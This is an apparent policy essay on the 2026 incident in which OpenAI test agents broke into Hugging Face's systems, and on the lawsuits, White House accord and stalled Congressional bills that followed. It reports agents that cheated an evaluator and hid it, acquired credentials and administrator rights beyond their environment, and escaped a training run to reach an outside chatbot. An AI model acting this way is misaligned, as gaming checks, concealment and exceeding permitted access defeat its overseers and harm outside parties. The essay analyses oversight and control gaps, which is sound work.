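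*Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, an essay on the European site Social Europe, argues that liability rules depend on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, and that they fail when thousands of interactions between agents cause the harm together. That may become a serious problem once agents from different companies interact, but it is a smaller one in this case because a single company trained the models, ran them and owned the environment. Intent may be the harder question here, since no employee chose to enter Hugging Face's systems.

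Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon after 27 September. He asked for a temporary injunction and sought to bar the company from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If a court granted this, OpenAI would need something close to prior approval to develop a new model. The judge would have to decide who the third party is and what standard it applies. A statute would normally give some guidance on both. The suit also seeks orders on children's use of ChatGPT and on advertising, which have little to do with the breaches.

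California has the most detailed case. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. NetNewsLedger's *California sues OpenAI over safeguards after AI agent hacked Hugging Face* (2026) rightly warns against reading the larger figure as 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had investigated the breach, published reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem other large laboratories share. No court had ruled on the allegations by mid-November.

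California is seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, however, and the state also wants any profits from unlawful conduct. The injunction matters more because it could set binding conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, but it would come months after the event and bind only OpenAI. It would also have to still allow testing, which developers use to discover dangerous abilities before release.

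Meanwhile, OpenAI voluntarily disabled the evaluation, cut the research environment's access to the internet and stopped the prototype. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own framework, and so required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI later suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about its cyber capability, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. OpenAI deserves credit for these costly decisions, but it wrote the framework and can change it.

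### Internal use, private facts and no power to stop

The breaches expose three separate gaps in the law.

Most rules don't cover internal use, the only use OpenAI planned for the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach. Extending the law to internal deployment would help only if it also covered training, where the message board began. Social Europe's essay adds that models are evaluated one at a time under the EU's AI Act, whereas this breach arose from communication among many agents. An evaluator who tested a single agent could easily have missed it.

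The company also holds the facts. Hugging Face could describe the attack but couldn't name the attacker. The UN panel relied on what the two companies disclosed and on an investigation by METR, which, along with the AI safety group Redwood Research, had worked with OpenAI on its review. If the complaint is right, the public still has no account of more than 50 of the incidents that OpenAI reported to California's investigators, so outsiders can't judge whether they are trivial.

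Even a fully informed official would have had no power to order a stop. In June, the decision to continue fell to OpenAI's on-call staff. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No regulator could reliably act within two hours, so a power to block would need to come with a standing rule that a run halts automatically when an agent leaves its permitted environment.

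Closing only one of these gaps would have achieved little. An agency with the power to block but no report from OpenAI would have had no reason to act in June, and one with a report but no power could only have asked OpenAI to stop. A duty to report any unauthorised internet access by an agent would have applied around 26 May, more than six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, whereas a duty limited to serious harm to outsiders would not have applied to this chain of events until July. The broader duty would also cover many minor cases, but a small expert office could read all the reports if the count of 80 is roughly right.

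### From these breaches to a superintelligence

People who fear superintelligence predict something much worse than a break-in that engineers end within days. Whether the breaches count as loss of control depends on the definition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses the term for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Under the stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be very hard or impossible, the Hugging Face breach doesn't qualify because OpenAI shut the models down, although it found a further copy from the same family on 29 July.

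Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, argues that a real system met three conditions for losing control by combining a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel accepts that the default interpretation is simply that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The agents in OpenAI's tests had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

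Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage of the panel's brief that applies to superintelligence. More competent systems make fewer ordinary mistakes, but when a system has the wrong goal, greater competence makes the failure worse because the system pursues that goal more effectively. This is a sound reason not to assume that better models will be safer. It doesn't establish how likely a disaster is, and the panel gives no probability or date.

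Research from before the breaches was weaker than either side of the public argument tends to admit. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. It assessed whether each study measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. It rated six properties "weakly plausible", replication "speculative" and situational awareness "weakly implausible", and judged loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". That label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Three of the six authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against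 superintelligence, so their sympathies don't easily explain the modest verdict.

The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and its main criticism is that no study carried over well to the real world. The 2026 breaches partly address that criticism, because they happened on live systems and in situations nobody had set up to provoke an attack on an outsider. They considerably strengthen the evidence for reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, and add some evidence of deception.

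The breaches provide much less evidence about self-preservation. Agents did acquire credentials and administrator rights as a means to an end, as theorists of power-seeking AI expect, but the end was a good result on a test. According to Legit.ng's account of the UN brief, some agents even chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the benefit of the group. A superintelligence that kept people from switching it off would need to protect its own operation, or at least its goal, for a long time against determined opposition.

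The evidence on capability has changed faster than any other part of the argument. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control in the strict sense, but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Bengio also led that report, so its agreement with the UN panel shouldn't count as independent support. On 1 December AISI published a test on a hardened simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists substantial caveats, including the lack of human defenders and a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

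The breaches show that capable agents sometimes pursue a goal by means their developers have forbidden, and that a leading developer can fail to notice for days. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nothing that happened in 2026 tested whether people could stop a system much more capable than themselves. Uuk and colleagues warn that for the most dangerous properties, strong real-world evidence may be impossible to gather responsibly. A government that waits for such evidence before acting may get it only from a worse accident.

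## The White House accord and the order on "Super Intelligence"

Before 2025, the US government placed one binding duty on frontier developers, which was only to disclose information. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make them report safety test results to the Commerce Department. They also had to report large computing clusters, according to SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. By December 2026 he had replaced it with a voluntary testing scheme, a one-page pledge by six companies and a task force.

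### Voluntary testing before release

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed the first AI order of his second term, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing onerous regulations. In December 2025 he turned to state laws, which were then the main source of new rules. FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* reports that he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to use federal broadband grants as leverage.

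This approach shifted in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic announced in April that it would limit the model's release, and some federal officials became alarmed. The White House drafted an order giving the government up to 90 days with such models before release. Companies pushed for 14 days, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, phoned the president to warn that the order would slow innovation, and the White House called off the signing. On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

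Under the order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Press reports generally describe this period as the 30 days before public release, but outside partners often get a model earlier than the public, so the government could see it sooner than those reports suggest. Trump also ruled out reading these provisions as authorising mandatory licensing.

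A government test of this kind can draw on secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work, which no private evaluator has. But the benchmark measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could take over AI research without being a good hacker. The period of access also depends on a planned release, so the scheme would probably have missed the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach, even with OpenAI's full cooperation.

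OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called it a step in the right direction, but wanted the government to be able to block releases that threatened national security. In Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said before seeing the final text that an opaque process could let an administration use security as a pretext to hold back a model for political reasons. Both concerns are reasonable, and a power to block releases with published criteria and a right of appeal would partly address both.

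### Two weeks in September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. Altman publicly agreed that slowing down would be worth it. Two days later Trump answered that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", as quoted in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

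On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives for lunch at the White House and signed an accord on AI safety with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) connects that shift with the approaching midterm elections. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails.

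Trump's view of regulation had changed less than his tone. That same morning he promised never to stifle the technology. The administration's attitude to outside evaluators did change. Officials had distrusted them because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development, and Sacks had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience".

Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The law firm Wiley explains in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* that the new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. The term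 therefore also applies to a program that recommends films.

The order puts no duties on companies. It gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition to the president, but did not specify whether the proposal would be public, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Only Congress could adopt the definition.

### The four layers of the accord

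The accord has four layers of controls and audits. It originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some. The table combines the September promises with those deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer | What the company promises | Who checks it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
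| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that they don't hack other systems | The internal team and the external auditor | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To make sure the controls work and that problems get fixed | The board committee, through reports | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
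| External auditor | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | The board committee, through reports | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the other layers | Nobody named | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer covers more than most laws do because it applies during training. It would have covered OpenAI's prototype, and the hacking clause was evidently written with the summer's breaches in mind.

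It is less clear whether the second layer would have helped. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outsiders. An internal team is of little use if its superiors can ignore it. The fourth layer partly addresses this by sending the team's reports to independent directors, but those directors still answer to the company's owners.

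Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the signatories meet to write the auditing standards themselves. Listed companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law sets standards for those audits, and auditors who ignore them can be punished. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators, so for them this part of the accord mainly adds a date.

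None of the four layers requires publication. The reports go to the board committee, and the accord gives the government no right to see them. The companies did agree in December to announce a roadmap for their technical controls, so the public may learn what a company plans to do without learning whether an auditor found that it worked.

The accord also contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Eastland notes that it has no legal weight. But Arnold & Porter's lawyers point out that if a company broke its word, regulators or private parties could sue it for unfair or deceptive practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act if the company was listed and had materially misled investors. They add that such commitments can come to define what counts as reasonable care, even for companies that didn't sign.

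A deception case needs a promise precise enough to be broken, and "robust internal controls" is too vague. The December dates are better because anyone with access to the facts can establish whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of review. Amodei told reporters it was "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, was among those who found it too vague. He argued in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing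 deserved so much faith after the summer's hacks.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to keep the United States leading the world in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. Sacks takes part as an outsider. Because the FTC polices deceptive business practices, Ferguson is the official best placed to sue a company for breaking the accord, and he also helps run the task force that negotiates the accord's deadlines.

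The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, until about February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Under its reported charter, the task force will also consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. This may be the most useful question it considers, because the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell about the Hugging Face breach.

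Two Democrats in the House criticised the initiative. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Recent history supports Trahan's point. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty with a signature, and his successor could dissolve the task force just as easily. Clayton responds that governance will develop through dialogue, and he cites the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples. But those models are based on statutes, and the Federal Reserve's examiners can demand a bank's records.

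### The administration's reasons

Trump's first argument is that the government already has enough power. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on 14 September, according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). Laws against computer intrusion and fraud apply whatever tool the offender uses, and they don't require a definition of AGI. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize such cases when they involve AI. The government also showed in June that it could act quickly against a developer, when it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national-security grounds. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers.

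The Anthropic case is the best evidence for this argument, because the administration in effect took a model off the market without a new law. But it did so by restricting foreigners' access, which gives it no obvious way to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, where the summer's trouble began. Criminal law usually applies after the harm is done, and, as in the Hugging Face case, there may be nobody who intended it. A power used case by case, without published criteria, is also what Jain warned about, and a company has reason to fear it more than a clear rule.

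The second argument is that the companies will protect themselves. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying of the signatories, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". He added that they would police one another. Some evidence supports this argument. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and Altman said the company would delay its share offering until it could make confident safety decisions. People inside a company also know its models far better than any official does. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, which developers also need for safety work.

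However, a company's losses are limited to what it owns, while the harm to others could be far greater. Amodei put the possible damage from a swarm of agents at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. Falling behind a rival can also ruin a developer, and that danger may seem more immediate than an accident. Companies also can't police one another without access to each other's models or audits. The accord has them meet to discuss standards but doesn't give them that access.

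The third argument is about China. "There's only going to be one winner here", Trump said when he signed the December 2025 order, and he argued that companies needing approval from 50 states could not build at all. If the first country to build much more capable AI gains a lasting advantage, then even a modest delay could do more harm than most accidents. Whether the race argument is sound is a question for the discussion of agreements between states, but even if it is, it is a weak reason to keep these four layers voluntary. The signatories have already promised to do the work, so a law requiring the same steps would slow them only through added enforcement and litigation. The argument is much stronger against licensing, which could hold up a model for months. A better reason to wait is that nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model looks like, and a statute would be harder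 to correct than a pledge. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

### The word and the thing

Trump has adopted the word "superintelligence" while rejecting most of what researchers say about it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", whereas Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* has "robust regulation". He would be rejecting international rules in the first version and strong rules in general in the second. In both versions he also opposed anything that would "control and stifle SI", so the difference is probably small.

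The new name is therefore not evidence that the administration expects machines far more capable than people. It could make such machines harder to legislate on. If Congress wrote the term's current federal meaning into law, a later statute on "super intelligence" would also cover systems that recommend films, unless it defined the term differently.

Other measures are better evidence that the government is serious. The NSA is to build a classified testing process, and the order also expands federal hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Two weeks after calling AI takeover a hoax, the president signed a document asking developers to monitor the alignment of their models during training. A government that saw only hype would have had little reason to take these steps, although an election five weeks away may have provided another motive. These efforts mostly address hacking and other misuse,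 which an official can take seriously without believing in superintelligence.

The federal government imposed fewer legal duties on AI developers in December 2026 than in January 2025. The task force's February report may recommend requiring developers to report their breaches. If Trump agreed, they would again have a federal duty to report on safety, about two years after he revoked the last one.

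## The safety bills that stalled in the United States Congress in 2026

By the end of September 2026, members of both parties in Congress had introduced bills to give frontier developers duties that a president could not revoke by order. Neither chamber had passed one by 4 December, when the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported still no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law.

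The table compares five of the proposals.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who could stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Release outside the company | Nobody, as long as the developer takes part in government testing |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Development, internal use and release | The commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
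| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Systems in operation | The developer, or the homeland security secretary after certain catastrophic incidents |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Advanced models sold in the United States | The developer alone |
| Senate draft on a duty of care (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Harm from AI products | The government, with a role for federal courts; details unsettled in September |

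### Testing before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests for loss of control, deception and usefulness as a weapon, then give the developer a report on the risks.

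The bill has no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even after a terrible result. The department would only draw up options for Congress, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise, and nationalising anything would take a second law. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, overstates the department's power. It claims that the department could nationalise a technology it judged dangerous, and that this would discourage anyone from advancing the frontier.

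A more serious weakness is the bill's definition of "deploy", which covers only giving access to people outside the developer's custody. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), written by a supporter of the bill at a research institute that fears superintelligence, criticizes it for not requiring developers to disclose anything before training or internal use. The ban on release would not have affected the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The department could perhaps have asked about the prototype, since the bill defines a developer to include anyone who has taken steps to start a large training run. But officials would first have needed to know that the model existed.

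Mark Warner of Virginia, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted the government to see models before release. His July bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. In September he introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. This bill would create an AI Safety Board, require access 45 days before release, and set a deadline for incident reports of 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases. Trump's June order allows the government up to 30 days of early access, but only if the developer agrees.

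In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner called talk of human extinction "over the top" and said he feared that swarms of AI agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. Hawley said he didn't know whether AI posed an existential threat.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. They had started work on the bill before the disclosure, and on 4 June had published a draft package that addressed catastrophic risk.

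The duties would grow with the size of the company. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it releases the model, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual outside audit. Roughly every three months, they would have to send the department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

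A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the department. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and would report to the government at least every six months. Under the White House accord, by contrast, the auditor needs no licence and reports to a committee of the company's board.

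The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the limits described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds except under this section, which partly answers the fear that an administration might use security as a pretext.

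This power to block is real, but the secretary probably could not have used it against OpenAI in July. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The damage at Hugging Face was far below those thresholds. A secretary might argue that the agents could have done far more damage elsewhere, and the bill's definition of "imminent" offers some support because it includes a risk that is merely "present". OpenAI's lawyers would surely have contested that reading.

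The reporting duty would have been more useful. The bill lists loss of control as a critical safety incident but doesn't define the term. If it covers agents that reach the internet against their developer's wishes, and if the models were above the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to send the government a report by about the end of May.

The text would also let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing would not be covered until Congress changed the law. The verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that standard to justify a great deal of risk.

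The main duties would also take effect slowly. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits, and the largest would have a year after the department licensed the first suitable verifier. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, much of it might not apply until 2028, after the AI Futures Project expects AI to have surpassed human AI researchers.

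### Kill switches, a duty of care and liability

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a similar switch in his AI Emergency Button Act but would let the company decide whether to use it.

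Neither bill would have done much about the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI could already shut its models down but was slow to notice what they were doing. A shutdown switch would matter more against a system that resisted being turned off, but it would have to work on every copy of that system.

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating a less specific rule, a "duty of care". According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a release.

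Such a duty wouldn't require Congress to keep updating a list of dangers. But Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and nobody yet has a good answer for frontier models. The White House accord might eventually provide one. Warner thought much of the draft dealt with reporting after an incident, and he argued that Congress couldn't wait for an incident to happen.

Hawley's second proposal relies on the courts. The trade publication MeriTalk reported on 30 September that he wanted companies to pay for harm caused by agents they had recklessly designed, and users to pay for harm caused by agents they had recklessly deployed. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Crowell & Moring list the bill as the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, as co-sponsor.

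This would help in cases like the Hugging Face breach, where intent is hard to show, because recklessness depends on what the company knew and how it acted. Hawley predicts that companies facing such liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to training. That seems likely for harms they can afford, but the threat is weaker for a catastrophe whose damages would exceed the company's assets.

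### One objection in the Senate

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to Cruz's committee the day they introduced it, and almost a year later they were still asking for a vote. They told congressional leaders in a letter that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Other senators tried the quicker route of unanimous consent, which skips the committee stage and most of the debate but fails if a single senator objects. Kennedy tried this on 16 September. He deliberately chose a small bill, telling Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the weeks after them.

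Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, arguing that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

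Paul's objection has some merit because many ordinary products run on frontier models and would shut down with them, although a compute threshold would keep small medical programs out of the law. But his demand for more study doesn't explain why the Senate did nothing, since Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is largely a study. It has a stated purpose of giving Congress test data before it regulates, and it requires recommendations within 360 days. A senator who wanted evidence first could have supported it, unless the senator objected to making companies provide that evidence.

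Warner's attempt took longer to reach the floor. He planned to ask for unanimous consent on 24 September (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*) but made the request on 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord with the companies. Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

Cruz was negotiating a rival bill at the time. According to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*, he generally believes that lighter rules give the United States an edge over China. But he doesn't oppose every safety law. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

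The two objections kept either bill from passing in an afternoon, but the majority leader could still bring the bills to the floor in the ordinary way, which takes days of debate and usually 60 votes. Thune didn't do so, although he had told reporters in mid-September that Congress could set guardrails without harming the country's position in the AI race.

### A package split up in the House

In the House, the first obstacle was the size of the package. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, ran to 269 pages and covered research funding, classrooms and worker training as well as frontier models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a single bill covering all these subjects would have gone to as many as eight committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore divided it by subject. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science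 Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The safety provisions went elsewhere, with Energy and Commerce taking the lead on the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* records a second referral to the Science Committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow," hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a package that would recombine the separated pieces.

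Splitting the draft made sense for the easier parts, which advanced within weeks. But it left the most disputed part without the popular provisions on jobs and schools that could have helped it through committee.

### The dispute over state laws

AI pre-emption has divided Congress since 2025, when Cruz tried to use Trump's tax bill to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1, according to a March 2026 statement from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner. House Republicans then considered adding it to the annual defence bill but gave up. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws drew opposition from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

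The 99–1 vote doesn't show what the Senate would do with the FRONTIER Act. Cruz's proposal would have removed state rules without adding federal safety rules. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would impose federal duties on developers in the same areas. It is aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could receive the incident reports and sue over violations, and states could still regulate how people use AI and protect children.

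Developers would benefit from having one set of audits and deadlines instead of several. Trahan called this "a single, clear national standard" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. States would give up existing rules for federal ones that might be weak or badly enforced, and that Congress would struggle to update. The slow start of the federal rules would leave states worse off unless state duties remained in force until the federal ones began.

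The June draft went further, with a three-year bar on state laws about how developers build AI models. Mollenkamp reported in CQ-Roll Call that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

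Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the election. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico, the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

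The change would let Democrats who defend state laws support a federal minimum, but companies would still have to obey the strictest state's law, so they would lose most of the benefit of pre-emption. The bill would probably also lose Republican votes in the Senate, and it needs some of those to pass.

### The recess and the last weeks of the session

The House had only the week of 14 September to act before recessing until after the 3 November election. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. In another interview he said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Sam Liccardo of California and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. The House left anyway, and the Senate followed at the start of October.

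The warning against haste is a fair criticism of the bills that senators tried to pass without a hearing in September. It is a weaker reason for not acting on the FRONTIER Act, because Obernolte and Trahan had published their first draft more than three months earlier. Some of Johnson's Republican colleagues objected more broadly. Roger Williams of Texas wanted to let private companies compete and grow first. Ralph Norman of South Carolina accepted that voters want guardrails, but said the guardrails would take a lot of time to work out and that he believed in limited government.

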